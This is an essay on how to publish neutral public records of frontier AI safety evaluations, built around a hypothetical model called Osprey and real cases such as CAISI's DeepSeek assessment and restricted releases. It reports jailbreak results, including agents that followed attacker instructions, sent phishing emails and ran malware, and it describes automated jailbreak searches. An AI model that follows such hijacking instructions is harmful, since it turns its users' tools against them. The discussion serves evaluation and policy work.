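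The box for aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug, shows that neutral information can still be damning. According to the box, the two main trials, taken together, found no meaningful difference from a placebo in memory, reasoning or functioning. Beside this finding are figures for serious harms, including swelling or bleeding in the brain. A publisher that softened such an entry to seem balanced would be helping the manufacturer.

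The comparison with a placebo is especially useful. Suppose 10% of people who take a drug get headaches, and so do 9% of people who take a placebo. The drug then accounts for only about one percentage point, but a leaflet that lists headaches as a common side effect gives the impression that the drug causes all ten. *Alternative package leaflets improve people’s understanding of drug side effects* describes a randomised survey in which three alternative formats, including drug facts boxes, helped readers understand which symptoms the drug caused better than the standard leaflet did.

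An AI record needs the same kind of comparison. Osprey answered 46% of the biology questions correctly and human experts averaged 31%, which shows how the model compares with people but not how much it would help them. A better entry would give the share of novices who completed a laboratory task with Osprey next to the share who completed it with only a search engine. These trials are slow and expensive, so that entry may often have to stay blank.

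The drug trials are encouraging, but they don't show that a similar table would work for AI. A drug has a defined use, and large trials count the same few outcomes in every patient. A general-purpose model has thousands of uses, and many of its worst possible harms have never happened. Even within medicine, *Developing principles* notes that Drug Facts Boxes can't be directly applied to the leaflets given to people considering joining a clinical trial in the UK.

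### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

A publisher may worry that readers will trust it less if it admits how uncertain its figures are. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues tested this in five experiments, one of them on the BBC News website (*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, 2020). Readers noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the numbers and in the source fell only slightly. Trust fell mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words, such as a statement that the true figure could be higher or lower, rather than as a numerical range.

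Osprey's biology score should therefore appear as "46%, with a margin of about 6 points either way". This margin reflects only chance variation in which questions the testers asked. There is a larger doubt about whether they drew out the model's full ability, and it is hard to quantify. A precise margin could make readers overconfident, so a sentence beside it has to state this doubt, even though this slightly reduces trust.

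### Grades, rankings and pass marks

Most people would rather read one letter than fifteen entries. Every shorter format hides something, however, and gives developers a particular way to look better than they are:

| Format | Example | What it hides | How a developer could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw results | 12 of 40 cyber tasks completed | Whether 12 is a lot | Push for tests that suit its model; bury bad results among many others |
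| Pass or fail | Passed the cyber test | Whether it passed narrowly | Repeat the test until it passes; lobby for a lenient limit |
| Letter grade | B | Which results are weak | Improve whatever raises the average most cheaply |
| Ranking | Third of six | How far apart the models are, and whether even the best is safe | Tune the model for the ranked tests |

A model that should fail a test can easily pass by luck. Suppose a model passes if it completes no more than 12 of 40 dangerous tasks, and its true chance of completing each one is 35%. It would complete 14 on average, which is a fail, but if the tasks are independent, it will still pass 31% of the time. A developer that runs the test three times and reports the best result has a 68% chance of a pass. The auditors in Gujarat reported many readings just below the pollution limit, and a verifier under pressure could similarly report a test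 score just within the pass mark.

Pass marks are still useful for holding a company to its own promises. If Calder's framework sets a limit of 15 tasks, readers should learn that Osprey stayed within it. The entry should list the score and the limit together, along with the fact that Calder chose the limit.

Letter grades depend on how somebody weighs unlike things. A model that scores 90 for security and 30 for biology safeguards has the same average as one that scores 60 for both, but a government worried about biological weapons should see them very differently. CAISI's estimate that V4 Pro was eight months behind has the same weakness, because it combines tests in five fields and gives each field equal weight. Equal weighting is reasonable, but somebody who needs a model for mathematics would learn more from the separate scores.

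Rankings put models in order even when the differences between them are tiny. On one test of graduate-level science, CAISI reported 91.4% for GLM-5.2, 90.9% for Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and 90.4% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, each with a margin of about two points. A ranking would put them first, second and third, even though the differences are too small to tell the models apart.

The official record should probably give raw results, and report a pass or fail only where a published limit exists. Readers would take an official grade as the government's verdict. Newspapers and consumer groups will produce rankings anyway, perhaps badly, but they can disclose how they weight the results and disagree with one another. The publisher could also offer a tool that lets readers choose their own weightings.

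### Three layers of detail

A hospital manager and a security researcher can't use the same document. The publisher could serve both with three layers, all built from the same results:

- a short page for most readers, with one line for each item in the record
- a technical report on the methods, the conditions of each test and the full results
- a data file that software can read, with a row for each result giving the model version, the test version, the date, the attempts, the successes and the state of the safeguards

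Each line on the short page should link to the matching row in the data file. If the verifier later finds that Osprey answered 135 biology questions correctly, not 138, the publisher can correct the row and update the other layers from it. The publisher can leave dangerous test questions out of all three layers.

The data file also needs to show which results can be directly compared. When CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking for censorship, it used a larger set of questions than it had for DeepSeek and warned that the scores were not directly comparable. Software that copied both sets of scores into one chart would omit this warning unless the file recorded which version of the test produced each score.

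A serious risk of layering is that the doubts may stay in the technical report. *Communication of anticancer drug benefits and related uncertainties to patients and clinicians* (Davis, Wagner and colleagues, 2023) compared official European documents about cancer drugs written for different readers. Regulators' assessors had concerns about the reliability of the evidence for almost all the drugs, but those concerns rarely reached patients or doctors. An AI publisher should therefore include on the short page any limitation that could change a reader's decision, even if that makes the page longer.

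### Testing the record on readers

People who write an official record are poor judges of whether it is neutral, because they already know what they mean. They should test drafts on the people who will use the record, including business customers, journalists, officials and members of the public. The publisher could give each reader one of several versions at random and ask factual questions, such as "Could somebody still get past Osprey's biology filter?" If readers of one version mostly answer no, that version needs rewriting. The publisher could also ask readers what they would do next, and check whether the order of the entries changes their answers.

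Readers should also judge whether the text is fair. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, 2026) offers a way to measure this. It defines a neutral answer to a controversial question as one that wins as much approval as possible from groups with opposing views while keeping their approval balanced. Stray tested the definition on AI models' answers to political questions, with 7,434 participants and 208,152 ratings. The default answers from GPT, Gemini, Claude and Llama leaned liberal, while Grok's did not.

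The same method could work for a public record, with people enthusiastic about AI in one group and people worried about it in another. Suppose 80% of the enthusiasts and 40% of the worried readers think one draft is fair, while a second draft gets 62% and 58%. Both average 60%, but the second is better balanced. Approval alone is a risky target because a vague sentence may offend nobody. The publisher should first reject any draft that readers misunderstand, then compare the rest for fairness.

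### CAISI's assessment of DeepSeek

CAISI's September 2025 assessment of DeepSeek is a hard case because good measurements may have reached the public in a partisan form. It helps to consider the test results, the choice of comparison models and the officials' statements separately.

Some of the gaps were very large. With a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's most secure model responded to 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on it were 12 times more likely to follow an attacker's instructions, and in simulations they sent phishing emails and ran malware. Stanford HAI notes that other independent researchers also found DeepSeek's guardrails easy to bypass. This agreement is the best defence of CAISI's findings. Divyansh Kaushik of the consultancy Beacon Global Strategies said in Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek*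 (2025) that the findings confirmed long-standing warnings.

The choice of comparisons is more open to criticism. Hartford, in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, calls the assessment a political "hit piece". Hartford makes uncensored AI models and strongly favours open ones, but several of the objections deserve an answer:

- CAISI left out open models such as Llama and Mistral, so readers could not tell whether DeepSeek was unusually weak or open models generally were. This is partly right. CAISI did include one American open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, but one model is a thin basis for comparison.
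- Some of the tests were private, so outsiders could not repeat them. Private questions do stop developers from training on the answers, but somebody independent should have access to check them.
- CAISI tested for Chinese government narratives but not for American bias. A neutral test would ask every model about several governments.
- Warnings about national security blurred the difference between running DeepSeek's files on one's own computer and using the company's app, which sends data to China. This matters a great deal for privacy. It matters less for jailbreaking, because a model that is easy to jailbreak remains so wherever it runs.

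Hartford also stresses that CAISI found no hidden backdoors, but NIST's announcement did not allege any.

The officials' statements did the most damage to neutrality. In the same announcement, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "American AI dominates", although CAISI had written, as MeriTalk reports, that including models did not "assert their superiority over any other model" and that its measurements had known limitations. Readers had little chance of distinguishing the officials' claims from CAISI's findings. The South China Morning Post attributed the phrase "adversary AI" to CAISI's report, while in NIST's announcement it appears in Lutnick's statement, and similar wording appears in a description of CAISI's tasks. Within days, Representative Darin LaHood cited the report to support a bill to ban DeepSeek on government devices. LaHood was entitled to do so, but a neutral publisher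 should not include political slogans with its data.

CAISI's later work was more neutral. On its May 2026 page about V4 Pro, CAISI quoted no officials and said it had chosen its tests in advance. It also explained that it picked the American model for the cost comparison by excluding models that performed significantly worse or cost significantly more per token. It reported a result in DeepSeek's favour, with V4 Pro cheaper on five of seven tests. In the GLM-5.2 assessment, CAISI put its overall judgment, its test results and the developer's claims in separate rows, and noted when the developer had reported nothing. A public record could copy that layout but leave out the overall judgment.

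### When can the law make a company speak?

In the United States, neutral wording also affects whether a disclosure law survives in court. A government that forces a company to publish something is regulating the company's speech, so the First Amendment applies. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, explain three standards that a judge might use:

| Standard | What the government must show | Usual outcome |
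|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | The law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest | The law rarely survives |
| *Central Hudson*, for commercial speech | The law directly advances a substantial interest and is no more extensive than necessary | Uncertain |
| *Zauderer*, for some required commercial disclosures | The disclosure is "purely factual and uncontroversial", reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome | The law usually survives |

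In *Zauderer* (1985), a lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might owe other costs. The Supreme Court let Ohio require such ads to mention those costs. For years, judges usually applied the ruling's lenient standard to factual disclosures required of businesses.

The Supreme Court made *Zauderer* less dependable in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), when it struck down a California law that required crisis pregnancy centres, which generally oppose abortion, to make disclosures about their services. The court held that abortion was "anything but an 'uncontroversial' topic". Companies now argue that even a true statement falls outside *Zauderer* if its subject is controversial. Courts have since blocked cancer warnings about acrylamide and glyphosate because scientists disagree about the risk, and experts disagree at least as much about catastrophic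 risk from AI.

In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit blocked part of a California law that made social media companies report twice a year on whether and how they defined categories such as hate speech. The court reasoned that the requirement forced a company to reveal "its policy opinion about contentious issues" (quoted in Goldman, 2024, *Ninth Circuit Enjoins Much of California’s Mandatory Editorial Transparency Law (AB 587)*). It therefore held that the reports were not commercial speech and applied strict scrutiny. According to MediaPost's *Court Sides With Musk*, Judge Milan Smith suggested narrower alternatives, such as having a company disclose a sample of removed posts without explaining why it removed them.

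A year later, Oregon won *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (2025) in the Ninth Circuit, defending a law that makes drug companies report facts about their prices. The companies had argued that the law forced them to endorse the state's view that they were to blame for high prices. The legal newsletter partoftheappeal reads the decision to mean that laws requiring reports to the government face strict scrutiny only if the reports must include a political or ideological statement.

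The first test for AI is xAI's challenge to AB 2013, California's training-data law. In March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continued. He thought the disclosures were probably commercial speech because they help the public compare models, but he applied the *Central Hudson* standard rather than the more lenient *Zauderer* standard. He left open whether California had asked for more than it needed, and warned that xAI had a "distinct possibility" of winning its First Amendment claim. xAI's trade secret argument was too general to succeed at that stage. Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic had already posted their summaries.

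xAI appealed. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes a brief in which the institute, a free-speech organisation, argued that transparency laws can help people decide as consumers and citizens. At the hearing on 18 November, the judges seemed sceptical of xAI's case and cited recent decisions upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change, according to Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*. They had not published a decision by 28 November, as Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, notes. Even if California wins this appeal, the ruling may settle only whether the law stays in force while the case goes on.

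Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask for facts about the product rather than judgments. By that standard, most of Osprey's record looks fairly safe, because the build number, the range of computing power and the number of successful attacks are facts that help customers compare products. SB 53's requirement to summarise assessments of catastrophic risk seems less safe, because the company must give a judgment on a disputed subject. Legislators could reduce the danger by requiring Calder to publish the reasons it recorded when it approved the release, instead of writing new ones on topics the state chose. The *X Corp.* judges suggested that a state could require disclosure of existing policies.

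A government that publishes its own findings does not force the company to speak. The First Amendment limits what a government can do to other people's speech, not what it can say itself. If a verifier tests Osprey and a public body posts the result, Calder has not had to say anything. The law still has to make Calder hand over the model and its records, which could raise questions about compelled speech and trade secrets. According to PYMNTS, Oregon's law lets the state publish what drug companies report, but allows it to disclose trade secrets only when this is in the public interest.

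Sending a report to officials first does not solve the problem if the company still has to write opinions for it. The Ninth Circuit blocked California's required social media reports even though they went to the state's attorney general. If the law also made Calder display the government's findings beside its product, it would again be compelling Calder to speak. A duty to show a plain link to the record would probably be easier to defend than a duty to display a grade.

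The government can lawfully publish its own findings without presenting them neutrally. Lutnick could praise American AI in an announcement about DeepSeek's test results, and another official could do the same for a favoured American company. To prevent this, the law creating the publisher would have to set rules for wording and comparisons, and keep officials' comments off the results page.

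## Who should see what, and when?

A fairly worded record can still give some people an advantage if they read it before everyone else. Arguments about fairness here often confuse access to information about a model with access to the model itself. A company can publish its test results while letting only a few organisations use the model, or sell the model to anybody while keeping the results to itself. Developers have already produced every combination:

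| | Anybody can use the model | Only selected people can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety results public | GPT-5.6 from July 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 |
| Safety results not public | Grok 4 in July 2025 | Models that a company uses only internally |

Equal access is easier to defend for information than for models, because giving one more person the record does almost no harm, while giving one more person a model that can break into computer networks might help a criminal. A regime can therefore publish the record to everyone at once and still let the developer release the model in stages.

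### The rule against selective disclosure

Securities law has dealt with unequal access to information for decades. Since 2000, the SEC's Regulation FD (for "fair disclosure") has restricted what American listed companies can tell favoured investors. The eCFR's *General rule regarding selective disclosure* requires a company that intentionally gives certain people material non-public information to give it to the public at the same time. If the company discloses the information by accident, it must publish it promptly, in practice within about a day. Information is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important.

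According to the SEC, the people covered are generally securities professionals and shareholders who may well trade on what they hear. A company can still share the information with its lawyers, or with anyone who agrees to keep it confidential.

Rice Business describes a study of trading in the 15 minutes before companies' earnings releases became public, both before and after the rule. Traders with advance access had been moving prices before the public got the news, and their advantage was striking when the news was good.

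Regulation FD would cover few of the cases that matter for AI, because it applies to companies with publicly traded securities and protects investors. If Calder Labs is privately held, it can tell one hospital about a failed test of Osprey 3 and say nothing to another. An AI version of the rule would also have to protect customers, and bind the staff of the verifier and the publisher as well as the developer. It should keep the exception for people who promise confidentiality, since a verifier could not work without that exception.

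### A ten-second lead

A regulator can also create unequal access by accident. Directors, officers and large shareholders report trades in their own company's shares to the SEC on Form 4. The SEC posted these filings on its free website, EDGAR, while a contractor sent them to paying subscribers. In *Run EDGAR Run*, Rogers, Skinner and Zechman (2017) compared when filings arrived by each route and looked at how the market moved around those times. An early version of the study covered more than 18,000 filings, according to IR Magazine's *Fast traders receive SEC filings ‘10 seconds early’* (2014).

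Most of the filings reached subscribers first. Chicago Booth Review's *CBR Briefing #31* reports an average lead of 10 seconds, with some over a minute. When subscribers had a lead, prices and trading volume began to move about 30 seconds before the filing appeared on the website; otherwise, most of the reaction came at the moment of public posting. This difference makes the finding convincing, because prices should have moved early in both groups if traders had guessed the news or heard it elsewhere.

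*How Quickly Do Markets Learn?* (Jackson, Jiang and Mitts, 2014) examined the same episode with many more types of filing. About forty subscribers were each paying roughly $15,000 a year. The length of the lead depended mostly on chance, so comparing short and long leads was almost like running an experiment. Each 100 seconds of lead was worth six to nine basis points (hundredths of a percentage point), or $600 to $900 on a $1 million trade.

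Ordinary investors, who saw the filings later, also seem to have overreacted to them. When others had a filing more than 100 seconds before it was posted publicly, 20% to 30% of the price movement that followed posting reversed within four days. Jackson and colleagues think this happened because ordinary investors did not know that others had already traded on the filing.

The SEC initially claimed that subscribers and the public received filings at the same time. Outsiders timed the deliveries and found that subscribers received them earlier, a lead caused by technical limits in the SEC's systems. In December 2014, after the *Wall Street Journal* exposed the problem, the SEC's chair promised Congress that filings would reach the public website first. A publisher of AI records should also time its deliveries from the outside, because it may not notice internally that its website is slow.

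### What statistics agencies allow

Statistics agencies face a harder version of the problem, because ministers want to see important figures early. The president's economic advisers usually see the US jobs report the afternoon before publication, and officials are not allowed to comment on it publicly until some time after its release. On 1 June 2018, a little over an hour before the figures came out, President Trump tweeted that he was looking forward to them. He gave no number, but bond yields rose within minutes, and the report turned out to be strong.

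Britain has stricter limits. A 2008 order caps early access to most official statistics at 24 hours, and in 2017 the Office for National Statistics stopped giving ministers routine early access to its own figures.

For years the US Labor Department locked reporters in a room with unreleased figures so that they could write accurate stories and send them at the moment of release. In January 2020 the department announced that it would ban computers from these sessions, because some news companies were using them to supply data to high-speed traders. Some people can therefore get a head start even when everyone obeys an embargo (a promise not to publish or use information before a set time).

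### A procedure for publishing the record

Under the release calendar for Osprey 3, Calder gives notice on 8 February 2027. These rules would fill in the steps that follow:

1. On 1 March, the publisher sends Calder and the verifier a draft under embargo. Calder has three working days to point out factual errors and request redactions.
2. The publisher logs everyone who sees the draft, including any officials, and publishes the list with the record. Nobody on the list may trade in shares that the record could affect.
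3. At noon UTC on 8 March, the publisher posts the short page, the technical report and the data file on its website together. Anybody can download them free, without an account.
4. The publisher confirms from several countries that the downloads work, and only then sends the record to news agencies and subscribers.
5. Calder may release the model a week later, on 15 March.

The trading ban matters even if Calder's own shares do not trade publicly, because a cloud company owns 21% of Calder and a bad result for Osprey could lower that company's share price. No publication hour suits every stock market, so using the same hour every time matters more than which hour the publisher chooses.

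The data file also reduces the advantage that investment firms get from good software. If the publisher posted only a long document, these firms would extract the figures in seconds, while a small newspaper might need a day. With the data file, fast traders will still react first, but everyone else can start with usable numbers.

Translations should come out at the same time as the English version. If the English version appears on 8 March and the Hindi version on 11 March, Hindi readers get four days before the release instead of seven. A human translator should check the translation of the short page, where a mistake could do the most damage. For the technical report, the publisher could use a machine translation and label it as one.

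A week gives readers five working days. A hospital could have its technical staff read the report by Wednesday and its managers decide by Friday. Critics could ask about a missing test while Calder still had time to run it. Journalists could read the record carefully and still publish before the launch, so they would not need embargoed copies. The publisher could hold an open briefing on the first day to discourage hasty headlines.

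Developers will resist the waiting period because it delays every release until a week after its record is ready and lets competitors learn what is coming, though Calder could spend the week preparing its servers. A longer period would help slow readers, but the test results would be older at launch and Calder would be more likely to change the model before then. If Calder does change it, the publisher should update the affected entries, but restart the week only if the change could make the model more dangerous. A release that fixes a serious flaw in the current model should not have to wait. Its record could appear on the same day, with a note explaining why there was no waiting period.

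### What to withhold

The right treatment for a sensitive fact depends on who would suffer from its publication and for how long:

| Kind of information | Example | What to publish | How long to withhold the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Details that help attackers | Biology questions; prompts that get past a filter | Totals, method and testers' effort | Until a yearly review finds them harmless |
| Unpatched software flaws | A flaw that the model found in a web browser | That the flaw exists, and when the details are due | Until the maker fixes it, or 90 days |
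| Trade secrets | Exact computing power; training methods | A range or a general description | Two years, renewable with new reasons |
| Personal data | A real user's conversation in a test transcript | The result, without anything that identifies the user | Permanently |
| Embarrassing facts | Calder studied its results for only four days | Everything | Not at all |

The time limits are judgments, and others could be defensible. The last row is probably the most important, because almost any embarrassing fact can be described as a trade secret or a security risk. A useful check is to ask what a competitor or attacker would do with the fact. For example, an attacker gains nothing from learning that Calder decided in four days.

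Publishing how much effort went into a test usually does little harm. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reports that the company used more than 700,000 GPU-hours on an automated search for jailbreaks that work across many kinds of request. Readers can learn from this figure how hard OpenAI looked without seeing any of the prompts that worked.

Flaws in other companies' software are more urgent because a published description can serve as instructions for an attack. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for such flaws, has long given software makers 90 days to fix one before it publishes the details. Since July 2025 it has also announced each flaw within about a week of reporting it to the maker, naming the product and the deadline but giving no technical details. The public learns early that a flaw exists, and the maker can't delay publication indefinitely.

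AI may make 90 days too short to fix flaws. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the first organisations to use Claude Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 serious flaws within about two months, and describes checking, reporting and fixing flaws as the new bottleneck. A volunteer who maintains a free program and receives fifty reports in a week can't fix them all on the usual schedule. The publisher could grant a single extension to makers that are visibly working on a fix. The record needs only a count, such as "40 flaws found, 31 fixed".

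### Who decides, and until when

The developer knows best which details are sensitive, but it also has the most to hide. Security officials understand attackers but tend to withhold too much, since nobody blames them for a fact that stayed secret. It seems best to let either of them propose redactions and have the publisher decide. A judge or another independent reviewer could hear appeals within a few days. The passage should stay hidden during an appeal, because nobody can undo a publication, but readers should be able to see that something has been left out.

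Suppose one of the cyber tasks that Osprey completed exposed a flaw in a widely used program. The record could mark the gap like this:

> Two paragraphs describing cyber task 17 have been withheld because of an unfixed flaw in another company's software. The verifier requested this, and the publisher approved it on 5 March 2027. The paragraphs will be published when the software's maker fixes the flaw, or on 3 June 2027 at the latest.

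Because of the final date, the passage becomes public unless somebody gives a good reason for an extension, so readers who want it don't have to ask for it and argue. The publisher's log shows how often the date is extended.

Under the redaction clauses in the California, New York and Illinois laws, a developer must keep the unredacted text for five years but never has to publish it, even after the reason for the redaction has disappeared. Legislators could easily fix this by requiring the developer to review each redaction every year and restore whatever no longer needs protection. They would also need to require the developer to keep the text for as long as it remains redacted. Otherwise, the developer could delete it after five years, before anyone was entitled to see it.

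New York protects reports of serious incidents more broadly. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident, and the reports are exempt from the state's public-records law. California has a similar exemption. There are good reasons to protect early reports. A report written within three days will probably contain mistakes, it may describe a weakness that still exists, and staff may write less candidly if they expect it to become public.

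These reasons are all temporary, and none applies to an entire report. Under a blanket exemption, a bank that runs its customer service on the affected model may never learn of the incident. The annual summary from California's emergency office will omit company names, so readers could learn from it that incidents are increasing but not whose product to avoid. A better rule would keep the original report confidential but require a short public notice within 30 days, giving the model's name, what happened, and whether the developer had fixed the cause. New York's DIGIT could perhaps introduce this rule itself by regulation.

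### Different detail for different readers

Some information is too dangerous to publish but useful to people who can act on it. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes deciding who receives it by subject. Only government would receive information about how developers build and deploy their models, such as the location of data centres or the details of a coming training run. Government, other developers and independent experts would receive test results, incident reports and descriptions of safeguards.

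Under the proposal, only developers that contribute reports may read those of others. Kolt and colleagues would also remove the reporting company's name from some damaging reports before sharing them with competitors and experts, though trusted officials would still see it. They admit that the categories overlap, since a training method that makes a model safer may also make it more capable. They also leave open how long before release the reports should arrive.

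Mulani and Whittlestone's *Proposing a Foundation Model Information-Sharing Regime for the UK* suggests that companies voluntarily report on computing power and test results to a small government team, perhaps one manager and two specialists. The reports would arrive at least a month before training starts and another month before deployment, if possible. Only trusted members of the team could read the unredacted text, and they would turn it into advice for other parts of government. A month's notice is reasonable for officials who have to prepare hospitals or power companies for a new kind of attack, but it would be hard to justify for officials who only want to know what is coming.

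The main objection to tiers is that they favour insiders. Large developers would learn about one another's mistakes, but a university or a new company with nothing to report would not. Kolt and colleagues would require independent experts to have very good information security, which many small civil society groups can't afford. They don't include the public among the recipients. Two of the co-authors worked at Google DeepMind, one of the companies that would receive the reports, though this doesn't make the argument wrong.

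Private channels can also weaken public ones. Once officials have the full results, they may feel less need for a public version, as may have happened with CAISI. A few rules could limit the problem:

- Every item in a restricted tier has a line in the public record, so people know that it exists.
- The publisher sets the entry requirements, publishes them and answers applications by a deadline.
- Researchers who gain access may publish their conclusions without the developer's approval, after a short check for dangerous details.
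- Small groups can read sensitive material in a secure room that the publisher provides, so they don't need their own.

For Osprey, the tiers might look like this:

| Reader | What they get | When | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | The record, with gaps marked | 8 March | None |
| Vetted researchers | Test transcripts and withheld methods | 8 March | Secure handling; no use for attacks |
| Makers of affected software | The flaws in their own products | As soon as testers confirm them | Work on a fix |
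| Other developers | Attack methods that may also work on their models | Once Calder has a fix, or after 90 days | Share similar findings in return |
| Government security staff | Unredacted results | From 8 February, as they arrive | Logged access; no trading |

### Models that only approved organisations could use

During 2026, developers and the US government restricted several models to selected users. Anthropic began in April with Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* names eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and mentions more than 40 other organisations without naming them. Anthropic published the model's system card at the same time. In June it announced about 150 more organisations, in more than 15 countries.

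The security argument for giving defenders the model first is strong. The model is unusually good at finding flaws in software, and each flaw is useful to both the software's owner and a criminal. Early access lets defenders repair some of their systems before attackers have a comparable model. Anthropic expected other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, and said in June that nobody, to its knowledge, had safeguards good enough for a general release. It also gave a basis for its choice of new partners, estimating that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

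The partners still gained information as well as protection. Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model that is also very good at writing software, so a bank that uses it learns how capable the next generation of AI will be before its competitors do. The public record should therefore be due before the first outside customer gets the model, even if the general launch is months away.

Confidentiality terms can widen the gap. *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others* (Babu, 2026) reports that the early agreements included protections partners had requested, partly because they feared attackers would target them. In May, Anthropic began telling partners they could generally disclose their involvement and share their findings, including with regulators, the media and the public.

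The government's role grew in June. Techzine's *U.S. determines who gets access to the most powerful AI models* reports that export restrictions required Anthropic to keep foreign users away from its newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company had no reliable way to tell who was foreign, so it switched both off worldwide. Two weeks later the government let more than 100 American organisations use Mythos 5 again. On 1 July, *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that both models were due to return.

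OpenAI started its preview of GPT-5.6 on 26 June. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that around 20 companies were included and that the government had approved their participation. OpenAI wrote only that it had "shared" their participation with the government. These could be very different arrangements, and customers left out would want to know whether OpenAI or the government had excluded them. *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout* (Stan, 2026) reported that the preview ended after 12 days, when the Commerce Department cleared a wide release.

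De Mooy calls the selection of approved organisations an industrial policy without accountability, because nobody had published the criteria. Researchers, small firms and civil society groups had no standing to ask for a place. OpenAI also argued that such a process should not become the default, because it keeps the best tools from people who need them, including those who defend computer networks. Both complaints seem fair. A delay of less than two weeks probably did little lasting harm, but an arrangement that lasted a year could determine which companies survive.

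There may also be no need to keep the method of selection secret. By October, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* had set out three levels of access to its models for security work, with the evidence applicants need for each. For example, a testing firm can qualify for the middle level with a recognised accreditation or public credit for finding a recent flaw. Anthropic aims to decide on applications for the lowest level within two days and the middle level within two weeks, and rejected applicants can try again after seven days. It reviews applications for the highest level with the US government and sets no target time. Meeting the listed conditions doesn't guarantee approval, and Anthropic can still narrow or withdraw access at its discretion. But it evidently thought it could publish most of the rules without helping attackers.

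A public record could make a restricted release much easier to judge. Compared with what OpenAI's announcement told readers about the GPT-5.6 preview, a full entry would need several more facts:

| Question | OpenAI's announcement, 26 June 2026 | What a public record should add |
|---|---|---|
| Who can use the model? | "A small group of trusted partners" | The number, by industry and country; names unless a partner shows a security reason |
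| Who chose them? | OpenAI had told the government who was taking part | Who proposed each partner and who could refuse |
| By what criteria? | None given | The written criteria |
| Why restrict it? | The government asked; stronger cyber abilities | The test results behind the decision |
| On what legal basis? | None given | The law used, or a statement that the limits are voluntary |
| How can others apply? | No procedure given | The procedure, a deadline for decisions and a route of appeal |
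| When does it end? | "In the coming weeks" | A date for review, and what happens if nobody acts |

De Mooy proposes that the release go ahead when the review period expires, unless the government invokes a specific legal power and explains why. She also wants every review to end in one of a few listed outcomes, such as release with conditions or a limited deployment, with written reasons. A public record could list the outcome and the reasons.

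Restricted and public versions of the same model may need a joint entry. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that the two products use the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. The record should therefore give one set of capability results for both and separate safeguard tests for each. Otherwise, a reader who saw only Fable's entry might think the model lacked dangerous abilities, when only the safeguards prevent users from reaching them.

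## Do disclosures of this kind inform the public?

A published record can change what people do only if they find it, read it, understand it, believe it and use it. Most studies of disclosure measure only one or two of these steps, which is partly why some conclude that labels work and others that they fail.

Suppose 1,000 people are about to start using Osprey 3. If 40% notice a link to the record, 25% of those open it, 60% of those understand it, 80% of those believe it and 25% of those act on it, the record changes what 12 people do. Making the wording clear enough for every reader to understand would raise that number to 20, while making the link visible enough for everyone to notice would instead raise it to 30. These rates are invented because nobody appears to have measured all of these steps together for frontier AI.

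### Who finds and reads the documents

No developer appears to publish figures on how many people open its system cards. The closest evidence is a survey in which Hugging Face asked people which sections of a model card they would read first, but it doesn't show how many people read model cards.

The length of the cards is unlikely to help inform the public. Workroom Productions' *How do LLM Makers Assess their Models?* (2026) counts 6 pages of assessment in the June 2024 card for Claude 3.5 and more than 200 in the April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview. Reading 200 pages at two minutes a page would take almost seven hours.

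Interviews give some idea of what people do instead. Cao, Dong and colleagues (2026) interviewed 21 American users for *Understanding U.S. Users' Security and Privacy Transparency Needs for Consumer-Facing Generative AI*. Fourteen had chosen a tool largely because it was popular, and ten of those took popularity as a sign that it was secure. One reasoned that if a big product caused a problem, everybody else would have it too. Fifteen had looked at official documents about security or privacy, but thirteen only skimmed the text and the other two had an AI tool summarise it.

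Twenty-one interviews can't provide national percentages. They were also about privacy, which affects users directly, so people are probably less interested in the results of a biological weapons test.

Surveys provide little evidence of what people know about the models they use. Enock and Margetts (2026), in *Large Language Models in the UK*, surveyed 2,002 adults in December 2025 and found that 93% had used a chatbot. The national figure is probably lower, since the participants came from an online panel and 89% rated their digital skills as good or very good. Between 63% and 70% trusted chatbots at least somewhat on subjects such as health, law and elections. The survey didn't measure what participants knew about models' safety test results, and no other survey seems to have done so.

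*Campus AI vs. Commercial AI* (2025) comes a little closer. It studied 116 students and employees who used both ChatGPT and their university's own chatbot. Among them, 78% knew they could switch the university chatbot to a different model, and 41% had done so. On a short test about how the university's service worked, 22% answered every question correctly. The participants were fairly educated, and the tool was provided by their own institution.

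### What readers understand

People who do read a summary may misread it, since even a single number can be ambiguous. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, showed eight chatbot users answers that were marked with the AI's confidence, such as 85%. Some took the figure as the probability that the answer was right. Others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One assumed that high confidence meant the system had already checked its work. Several switched between meanings during a single interview.

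Osprey's record has the same problem. The model answered 46% of the biology questions correctly, and a customer might conclude that it gets most biology homework wrong. The customer might also think a higher score would be better, but the test measures dangerous knowledge, so a higher score means more risk. The line needs a note on which direction is worrying.

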